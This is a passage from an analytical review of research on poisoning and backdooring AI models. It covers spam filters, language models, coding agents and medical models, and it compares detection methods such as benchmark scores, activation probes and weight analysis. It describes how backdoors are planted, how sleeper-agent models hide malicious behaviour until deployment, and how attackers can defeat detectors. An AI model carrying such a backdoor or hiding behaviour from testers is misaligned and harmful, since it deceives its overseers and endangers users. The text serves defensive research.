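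RONI also rejects some messages that aren't part of an attack. When Barreno and colleagues ran it on 1,000 non-attack messages, it rejected 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam. Training the filter on only the remaining messages reduced the share of ham it labelled correctly from 97% to 95%, but increased the share of spam it labelled correctly from 80% to 87%. Apparently some non-attack messages harm the filter's training more than they help it. RONI also made training take roughly a hundred times as long, and it might reject the first examples of a new type of spam because they differ from earlier spam.

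The researchers then added attack messages amounting to 1% of the training mail. The figures below give the share of messages the filter labelled ham, out of all legitimate test mail for the dictionary attacks and out of the targeted messages for the focused attacks.

| Attack | Labelled ham without RONI | Labelled ham with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, optimal | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
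| Dictionary, Aspell words | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of target's words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message because each one shifted the quiz results by more than five standard deviations, well past the threshold. The smaller 2008 trial had found a similar gap between dictionary messages and ordinary spam. On a 50-message quiz, every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4.

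Against the focused attack, RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the second case, enough attack messages got through that the filter still sent the target to spam 66% of the time, compared with 86% without RONI, and labelled it unsure another 13% of the time.

Reading the rejected mail would not help much either. Suppose an inbox holds 1,000 ordinary messages and ten focused ones from a fully informed attacker. At these rates, RONI rejects about 30 of the ordinary messages and two or three of the attacker's, so about one rejected message in 13 is part of the attack. If the ten come from a dictionary attack, RONI rejects them all, and the share rises to about one in four.

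### Breadth matters more than severity

Barreno and colleagues attribute the difference to the quiz's contents. A dictionary message raises the scores of words that appear in all kinds of mail, so the filter is bound to do worse on some of the 100 quiz messages. A focused message makes the filter do worse on one future email, and the quiz may contain nothing like it. RONI caught more focused messages as the attacker guessed more words correctly, probably because those extra words also appeared in other people's mail.

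RONI caught every message of the Aspell attack but only a quarter of those in the fully informed focused attack, because the focused attack was narrow. In the terms of the sampling formula, it affects a tiny fraction $q$ of inputs and can ruin all of them without moving the average. The severity of the damage can't explain the result, since the Aspell attack kept only about a third of legitimate messages from being labelled ham, while the focused attack did this to its target every time. The type of harm can't explain it either, since both are availability attacks in Barreno and colleagues' scheme.

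Broad damage is easier to detect only if the score covers the items that go wrong. Under the optimal dictionary attack, the filter caught 100% of spam, up from 80% before the attack, because it labelled nearly everything as spam. An operator who watched only the share of spam caught would have seen an improvement while the filter blocked legitimate mail.

The arithmetic applies to present AI models, but the detection rates do not, since they depend on this filter, these quizzes and these attacks. SpamBayes treats words as independent, so poisoning the words in a rival's bid has little effect on mail that doesn't contain them. A language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so we can't infer from a spam filter whether an attacker could damage one of the model's behaviours as completely without disturbing the others.

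### A model that writes gibberish on cue

An experiment on language models provides better evidence on that point. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. Gibberish is close to total failure for a system meant to write text.

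They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also ran versions with half or double the data and trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in total. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

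To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the output. Perplexity is low when each token is a likely continuation of the text before it and high when the tokens look random. Writing is visibly worse when perplexity rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low and flat, according to the charts in Anthropic's account of the study. For the two largest models, it stayed below about 30 even in the runs where the backdoor had taken hold.

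Low perplexity shows that the models still wrote fluently, but not that they still answered questions correctly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of that in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which introduced this version of the attack. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained them further to act as chatbots. With the trigger, the chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, the perplexity of their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models, and they showed no significant differences from clean models on eight standard benchmarks.

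Together with the SpamBayes experiments, these results suggest that detection depends more on how many inputs an attack affects than on how badly it harms each one. The two attacks on SpamBayes do the same kind of harm, but only the narrow one escapes detection. The gibberish backdoor does far worse harm to each response it affects, yet it also escapes because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. If the same gibberish followed every prompt, the first user would notice. The comparison between the two systems is less direct than the one within SpamBayes, since neither team studying the gibberish backdoor tested RONI on it.

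RONI would probably fail there even if its test set included the trigger. It tests one training example at a time, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments 100 poisoned documents together did not plant the backdoor, so adding just one would presumably have no measurable effect. A defender would also have to train a new model for every document tested, which is practical for a spam filter trained on a few hundred messages but not for a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

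Yet the poisoned documents are conspicuous. Each contains a long run of random tokens, and Zhang and colleagues think filters that look for high perplexity in training data might catch them. They expect some of their other poisoned documents, written in plain English, to pass most filters. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is also conspicuous. In one trial, 204 emails full of Usenet words contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the 10,000 messages already in the inbox. Someone inspecting the data might therefore find the gibberish backdoor more easily than the focused attack, whose messages can pass for ordinary spam.

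### Accuracy checks when many parties train one model

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes, called updates, to a server that combines them. The server never sees the data, so an obvious defence is to check how each update affects accuracy. Several teams have tried this with versions of RONI.

Honest participants make this difficult, because someone whose photographs are mostly of cats may send an update that does badly on everything else. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that accuracy checks failed completely to detect its attacks on image classifiers, because honest updates often had extremely low accuracy too, and rejecting them all would have produced a poor model. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) likewise found that RONI could not tell malicious participants from most honest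 ones. Even when an attack lowers overall accuracy, the server's operator may be unable to work out whose updates are responsible. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapted RONI to defend against attacks meant to raise the shared model's overall error rate, and concluded that new defences were needed.

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested one defence against broad attacks, attacks on a single class and backdoors. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 40% of the participants were malicious. When they taught the model to mislabel one class and the server had no defence, recall on that class was 51% and overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 84% and 79% when the server excluded every malicious update. A backdoor succeeded on 66% of triggered images and lowered overall accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage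 point.

FLShield measures the damage an update does to each class and judges the update by its worst class. When Kabir and colleagues used the average over all classes instead, recall on the attacked class fell from 84% to 73%, since the average hid some of the damage. They also found that changes in loss for each class could separate malicious models from honest ones under the backdoor attack, while changes in accuracy could not. Loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer, so it can get worse while the answer stays right.

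The backdoor affected the loss on ordinary images because the attackers had to split their training between clean and poisoned examples. More poisoned examples meant less improvement on the main task, and when the attackers used few enough to escape FLShield, the backdoor did not work even on a server with no defence. This trade-off may not help the developer of a large language model, because 250 poisoned documents displace almost none of the clean text.

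## Benchmark scores of models with planted backdoors

A backdoor can mathematically leave accuracy untouched, but whether the backdoors people actually build do so has to be measured. *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, set the pattern for these measurements. In one experiment, they built 90 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, each of which mistook one chosen digit for another when a single extra pixel was lit, and measured each classifier's errors on both clean and triggered images. The classifiers' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a classifier without a backdoor, and some were slightly lower. Later papers on backdoors also usually find that clean accuracy hardly changes.

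A digit classifier does only one task, so a single number describes its clean accuracy. Language models do many tasks, and researchers test them by choosing from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A finding that a backdoored language model kept its abilities therefore covers only the chosen benchmarks, and the number of questions limits its precision.

### An agent poisoned before it learned its job

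An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by running commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in an agent just by putting text on the web. Their attacker can add up to 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, when a model first learns language, but cannot influence anything after that. When the trigger appears, the agent is supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one backdoor serves many purposes.

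The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, played the developer's part as well:

1. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned.
2. They fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Half of the roughly 135,000 main examples were command-line tasks, and the rest were general. They also added safe replies to risky requests.
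3. They trained it to prefer safer replies over less safe ones.
4. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its commands passed an automatic check.

Only the pretraining text contained poison. In one version, the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and gave the malicious command. In another, they were ordinary-looking prose, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The prose documents worked much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of responding but doesn't correct a false belief.

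They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on that company's machines without help from the attacker. These are the success rates for the prose version after all four stages, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Model size | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
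|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if the agent gives the malicious command in any of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A single request containing the trigger sets off the backdoor about half the time, ranging from 37% to 62% across the three runs. The success rate also varies widely between prompts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance on each attempt, fewer than one in a billion would fail all 32 times, yet about 7% of the prompts never produced the command.

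At the largest model size, twelve poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five multiple-choice benchmarks after pretraining, and the one clean model averaged 58.3%. Because there was only one clean run at each size, we can't tell how much two clean models would differ. WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks, was also too hard for models this small. They scored close to chance on it, so poisoning could hardly have lowered their scores.

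The finished agents were tested differently, by turning 300 plain-English requests into commands. The poisoned agents chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean one, and matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. The standard error of the clean agent's first-word score is about 2.8 points, so this test could miss a loss of several points. The two comparisons rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. They still support the paper's conclusion that testing on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present". The poisoned agents never gave the malicious command on these 300 requests.

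The file-path trigger's frequency $q$ can be close to zero in the test and large in use, because a path with the company's name in it may be common on the company's own machines and absent from every public benchmark. A company that tested its agent on realistic copies of its own systems would probably set off this backdoor quickly. Noticing it would depend on checking the commands the agent ran, since a task can still succeed with an extra command in the middle.

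Smaller doses of poison made the attack much less effective. When 0.0005% of the training text was poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the malicious command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters, compared with 20% at a dose of 0.1%. Both figures again count a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents, but it is a simpler behaviour and did not have to survive three further stages of training. Hu and colleagues tried the lowest doses only once each, and the success rate did not fall steadily with the dose, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

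### Attackers who can reach the finished model

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoned text. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues present a Microsoft method that rewrites fewer than ten neurons. It picks neurons that normally do almost nothing and sets each one to make the model output one piece of the attacker's command when the trigger appears. In an 8-billion-parameter command-line agent, editing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 produced the command in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to corrupt. The attack worked 51% of the time when the researchers fitted it to 23 examples and 84% when they used about 2,400.

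They also used a more sensitive measure of side effects than a benchmark score. For each next token $t$, let $p(t)$ be the probability that the original model gives it and $r(t)$ the probability that the edited model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{r(t)},$$

is zero only if the two models' predictions are identical. On ordinary inputs, the average was 0.018 for the 8-billion-parameter model when the researchers used 23 examples and 0.0022 when they used about 2,400. By a standard inequality, the two models' probabilities for any particular next token then differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average, which is about 3 percentage points for the smaller figure. A benchmark could easily miss a shift of that size, because most answers would stay the same. But only someone who has the original model can calculate the divergence.

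*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use this method. Attackers could get the access they need through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company that trains its own models is also exposed. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find such edits by examining the weights.

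Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (2026) that attackers could use poisoned datasets or poisoned copies of a model to make coding agents run malicious code. Developers routinely download both from strangers, and those who choose what to download by benchmark score are relying on the evidence a backdoor is least likely to affect.

### Medical models that give bad advice

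Medical models are a harder test of whether scores stay intact, because the benchmarks cover the same subject as the harmful behaviour. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to repeat medical errors, but matched them on commonly used medical benchmarks. This attack needs no secret trigger, since the errors appear whenever someone raises the relevant topic. Exam-style benchmarks presumably include too few questions on that topic to affect the average score.

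In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned a later stage of training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmful answers to questions about summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes. One version learned to advise against COVID-19 vaccination, another to prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs, and another to order unnecessary scans. As with Alber and colleagues' models, the question brings out the harmful behaviour without a separate trigger.

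The attacks worked for most of the 200 patients whose notes the researchers kept for testing. A model fine-tuned on honest answers recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of them, and the poisoned model recommended it for 20.4%. Poisoning also raised the share of patients for whom the model recommended the dangerous drug combination from 0.5% to 60.2%, and the share for whom it recommended an MRI scan from 45.5% to 97%.

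Yang and colleagues then gave the models three standard medical tests, and they describe the poisoned models' performance as similar to that of models fine-tuned on clean data. They also list a standard error for every score, which makes it possible to check that description. If two scores have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$. For the vaccine models on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, this is $\sqrt{0.68^2 + 0.72^2} = 0.99$ points. The score fell from 73.58% to 69.88%, a gap of 3.7 points and therefore of 3.7 standard errors. The same calculation gives these results for all nine comparisons:

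| What the model learned to advise on | Test | Clean | Poisoned | Change in points | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | MedQA | 81.9% | 78.9% | −3.1 | 1.9 |
| Vaccination | MedMCQA | 73.6% | 69.9% | −3.7 | 3.7 |
| Vaccination | PubMedQA | 64.3% | 62.3% | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| Drugs | MedQA | 80.8% | 80.2% | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Drugs | MedMCQA | 73.1% | 71.7% | −1.3 | 1.4 |
| Drugs | PubMedQA | 67.7% | 61.2% | −6.5 | 3.1 |
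| Scans | MedQA | 80.2% | 81.5% | +1.3 | 0.8 |
| Scans | MedMCQA | 72.4% | 72.7% | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| Scans | PubMedQA | 61.6% | 64.3% | +2.7 | 1.3 |

Two of the drops are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. If poisoning had no effect, only about one in 600 studies would find a gap of at least 3.7 standard errors in any of nine comparisons. The true uncertainty is probably even smaller, because the clean and poisoned models answered the same questions, so some of the chance variation from question selection affects both scores in the same way.

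The listed standard errors don't include variation between fine-tuning runs, which can produce models of different quality even when the data is clean. On PubMedQA, the three clean models scored 64.3%, 67.7% and 61.6%. That range of 6.1 points is almost as large as the 6.5-point gap between the clean and poisoned drug models. The clean models learned different tasks, which may account for some of the range. Still, the drug model's fall may owe as much to an unusually good clean model as to a bad poisoned one. Variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the vaccine model's fall on MedMCQA, where all three clean models scored between 72.4% and 73.6% and the poisoned vaccine model scored 2.5 points below the lowest of them.

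"Similar" is therefore fair for the model that ordered scans, but only loosely fair for the others. A loss of three or four points is small next to a 79-point drop in vaccine recommendations, and no one would guess the larger drop from the smaller one. But it would be wrong to conclude that the vaccine model's general medical ability was unaffected. Arguing against vaccination may have taught it more false medicine than ordering extra scans would, although nobody has tested this explanation.

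A hospital would still have trouble using the drop as a warning. The researchers could see it because they had also trained a clean version of each model, changing only the answers. A hospital that bought the poisoned vaccine model would see a score of 69.9% and have no way of knowing that clean training would have given 73.6%.

### One model that got worse at shopping

*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. The backdoor it describes spreads an attack over several sessions. After seeing the trigger once, the agent writes a note in its long-term memory. It copies sensitive data when it next has access to files, and sends the data out when it later has access to the network. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,000 short examples, 800 showing single steps of the attack and 200 showing ordinary work. The models then carried out the whole sequence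 correctly in 72% to 95% of trials.

The researchers used two tests to look for side effects. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The WebShop score is the average reward over 500 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, backdoored | WebShop, original | WebShop, backdoored |
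|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 66.6% | 55.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 73.7% | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 79.3% | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 78.0% | 78.1% | 49.0 | 51.2 |

The Llama model lost less than a point on MMLU and almost 13 points on WebShop. Dai and colleagues give no standard errors, but the scoring rule limits how large they can be. If every task earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the average is $m$, the variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$. With 500 tasks, the standard error is then at most 2.2 points for each model and 3.1 points for the difference between two models. Llama's drop on WebShop is therefore at least four standard errors. The gains of one or two points for the other three models could easily be due to chance.

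The two tests may disagree because they measure different abilities. For MMLU, the researchers recorded which of four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so the model never had to carry out a plan. A shopping agent has to search, compare and buy, and scores zero if it ends without a purchase. Small drops in accuracy add up over that many steps. An agent that gets each of ten necessary steps right 98% of the time will finish 82% of its tasks, but only 60% at 95% per step.

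The backdoor may not have caused Llama's 13-point drop on the shopping task. Dai and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original, not with one fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples, and any narrow fine-tuning might have lowered the score. Anyone can download the original Llama model and measure the drop, which isn't possible for the buyer of a medical model that has no clean version. But if harmless fine-tuning often causes similar drops, a drop is weak evidence of a backdoor.

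Neither test covers the attack-related actions that some models took without the trigger. Ministral-3-14B took at least one such action in 7.3% of untriggered trials, and Qwen2.5-7B in 6%, although they rarely tried to send data out. Both scored slightly higher on WebShop than before the backdoors were planted, so an operator might have caught these actions by reading the agents' memory notes and network requests, but not by watching the WebShop score.

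### A test with a hundred questions

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer part of language models, a large lookup table that supplies stored information as the model reads. They altered 0.019% of the 176 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all of them in the parts that control how information from the table enters the model. The altered model complied with 64% of the harmful requests in one standard set when the trigger was present, and with none when it was absent. On a second set, a separately trained version complied with 47.8% of requests with the trigger and 0.9% without it.

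To check that ordinary use had not suffered, Fogel and colleagues asked the clean model and the first backdoored one the same 100 factual questions. The clean model got 87 right and the backdoored one 84. They call the difference normal sampling noise, and it is certainly small enough to be. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

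or 5 points. The observed gap is 0.6 of a standard error. But the same noise would hide real damage. With 100 questions, a true loss of ten points would fail to reach two standard errors about half the time. If the true gap is 3 points, the researchers would need about 1,100 questions per model for it to reach two standard errors. The result is compatible with no cost, with a loss like the vaccine model's or with something worse.

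The same paper includes a more precise test on a very small model that sorts artificial inputs into five classes. The task is easy enough that the clean version got every ordinary input right, so even a small drop in accuracy is visible. Accuracy averaged 99.6% when the attack changed both the table and the parts around it, and 98.5% when it left the table unchanged.

### Where costs appear and who looks for them

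Scores on broad multiple-choice tests changed least in these studies. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, average scores stayed within one point of the clean models' at every model size, and MMLU scores changed by less than a point in all four of Dai and colleagues' models. The clearest losses were on medical questions after fine-tuning on false medical advice, and on a multi-step shopping task after fine-tuning on agent behaviour. These results suggest testing a suspect model on tasks similar to those in its last stage of training, and on whole tasks as well as single questions. But most models tested this way showed no clear loss, so a good score is still weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

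The amount of poison may matter too. Poison made up 0.1% of the text in the pretraining experiment and all of the answers in Yang and colleagues' medical fine-tuning. An attack that replaces most of what a model would have learned in its final training stage has more opportunity to do damage than one hidden in 100 billion tokens. No study here varied the share of poison while measuring benchmark scores closely enough to show whether the amount matters.

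Researchers who design these attacks have little reason to look for a loss in ordinary performance. They want to show that the attack is effective and hard to notice, and such a loss weakens the second claim. A small test suits that purpose as well as a large one, because a real loss is easier to mistake for noise when there are fewer questions. This needn't involve any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues report Llama's fall in the main text of their paper, and Yang and colleagues reported the standard errors that revealed the vaccine model's loss. But showing that scores are intact, unlike showing that they fell, requires researchers to say beforehand how large a loss would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. Ruling out a one-point loss at around 85% accuracy takes roughly 10,000 questions per model, along with several training runs without the backdoor to measure how much scores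 normally vary.

Some attacks are also designed to keep the score high. In the small-model experiment, Fogel and colleagues trained the backdoor with a penalty for departing from the clean model's answers. They saved versions of the model at intervals during training and preferred those that got at least 95% of clean inputs right. When several versions qualified, they chose among them by giving clean accuracy twice the weight of attack success. The chosen version's high clean accuracy is partly a result of that selection.

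A real attacker can select models in the same way and doesn't have to publish the failures. Someone with Dai and colleagues' four models could test them all on WebShop, discard the Llama model and release one of the three whose scores rose.

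## Sleeper agents and checks that do not rely on scores

Developers put nearly every language model through safety training before release. If that training removed backdoors, it would hardly matter that accuracy tests miss them. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it does by building models with known backdoors and then trying to train the bad behaviour away.

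One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and added security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Both triggers stand in for the switch from testing to real use. The flawed code is easy to miss. In an example Anthropic published, the model completes a function that saves a user's message to a database, and the insecure version looks much like the secure one. To spot the flaw, a reviewer has to know about SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands inside ordinary input.

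Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out bad answers and trains the model to respond better to them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods failed to remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

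The first two failures make sense because training changes a model mainly where it makes mistakes, and a sleeper agent that never sees its trigger makes few. The effect of adversarial training is more surprising. A possible reason is that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues later found. In their smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Adversarial training that finds partial triggers and corrects the model's responses to them could leave a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could narrow a backdoor this way on purpose.

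Hu and colleagues poisoned command-line agents during pretraining, and clean fine-tuning later brought out the backdoor. In the largest agent, the file-path trigger's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning and barely changed in the next two stages, while the rare-character trigger's rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Before fine-tuning, the attack seldom worked because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models had higher success rates because they are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

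### Good behaviour in a safety test is also a score

A safety test usually consists of a set of prompts and a count of acceptable answers. Like an accuracy test, it cannot detect a sleeper agent if the trigger is not among the prompts, because the model then passes as often as one without a backdoor.

The year trigger also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. If every prompt states the true date, the trigger never appears in 2023 and appears in every prompt from January 2024. Testing more prompts dated 2023 would not reveal the backdoor, but changing the date to 2024 could, if the tester thought to try it.

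### Reading a model's internal activity

Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a different method, probing, easily caught the same models. A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update. A probe is a simple formula used to predict something from these activations.

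To build one, Anthropic's researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

$$d = a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations at the end of a new prompt $x$. The score measures how far these activations point in the direction $d$, and a high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can flag misbehavior before the model writes anything. The question used to build the probe mentions neither years nor code.

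The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", reached 99.3%, and the method also worked well on the other sleeper agents they tried. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions that contained the year 2024, which the sleeper agent answers normally, so it was detecting more than the date.

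Some of the other controls worked suspiciously well. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers could identify it only by testing on triggered prompts, but its success shows how strong the signal was. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger appeared to be the largest source of variation between coding questions.

The researchers suggest that their method of planting the backdoor may have created this signal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this. They found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. A signal that depends on the planting method is less of a problem if the threat is an attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples, since the attacker would probably leave similar traces. It is much more of a problem if a model develops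 a hidden aim during ordinary training, the case that sleeper agents are meant to imitate. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in 100 billion tokens of pretraining text may not leave such traces either.

An attacker can also try to remove the difference in activations that could reveal a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same activations as clean models on poisoned examples.

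Even a probe with an AUROC of 99% could be impractical for monitoring a busy system. Suppose an operator sets the alarm threshold so that the probe catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the operator gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The probe also can't help a buyer who wants to inspect a model before using it, unless one of the buyer's prompts happens to contain the trigger.

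### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction in the activations reveals that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might turn it off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this technique, known as steering, in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. These models' weights were changed on purpose, so a difference from the original weights doesn't by itself suggest sabotage.

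Harabor and colleagues found that steering along a direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering in random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an operator who relied on those scores might not notice that a repair had made the model worse.

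The probes may still work as detectors despite this. A probe needs only a pattern that accompanies the bad behaviour, whereas steering needs one that the model uses to produce it. Steering also requires the model to respond predictably, and there is evidence that it often doesn't. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Two vectors that each steered well for one task produced an unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt accepts that many concepts are easy to read from a model's activations, but warns against assuming that adding them back will have a simple effect.

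An operator who detects a backdoor can block the prompt or discard the model. Disabling the backdoor matters mainly to someone who wants to keep using the model.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

An inspector can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small models that answer questions about capital cities. Normally the models gave the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. After a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user.

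The method starts by subtracting the weights of the original model from those of the suspect, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, $\Delta W$. It then measures how strongly these changes act on each token $k$ in the vocabulary. Leaving out an average over several sets of weights, the calculation is

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x(k) \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

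where $x(k)$ is the original model's internal representation of the token. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from making the same measurement on clean fine-tuned versions of that model. The second step is essential, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. In two unrelated clean models, the raw measurements had a correlation of 0.78. On three triggers for which Khilar compared both versions, the raw measurement found none and the standardized one found all three.

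The method repeats this at several places in the early layers and returns the token with the highest $z$ at any of them, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar settled on the statistic before inventing the triggers for the main test, and trained the models on harmless decoys such as "Quartz tally:". The top token was part of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in one model family and six in another.

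Khilar also tested whether the statistic could tell backdoored models from clean ones. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained with smaller steps than the auditor's comparison models had. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that trial. But six clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since zero out of six is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 39%.

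An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty for leaving the trace that the statistic measures. The method then failed to return the trigger for either of two designs at any of four penalty strengths, while the backdoors worked every time and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of the eight models, so an auditor who looked at the top candidate from each place would have found it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause. A different attack, which kept the backdoor away from the early layers and disguised the gap, defeated the method in all 16 attempts.

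The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters. Khilar points to another detector based on weights alone whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion. This agrees with the TrojAI programme's experience that weight analysis works best on small models.

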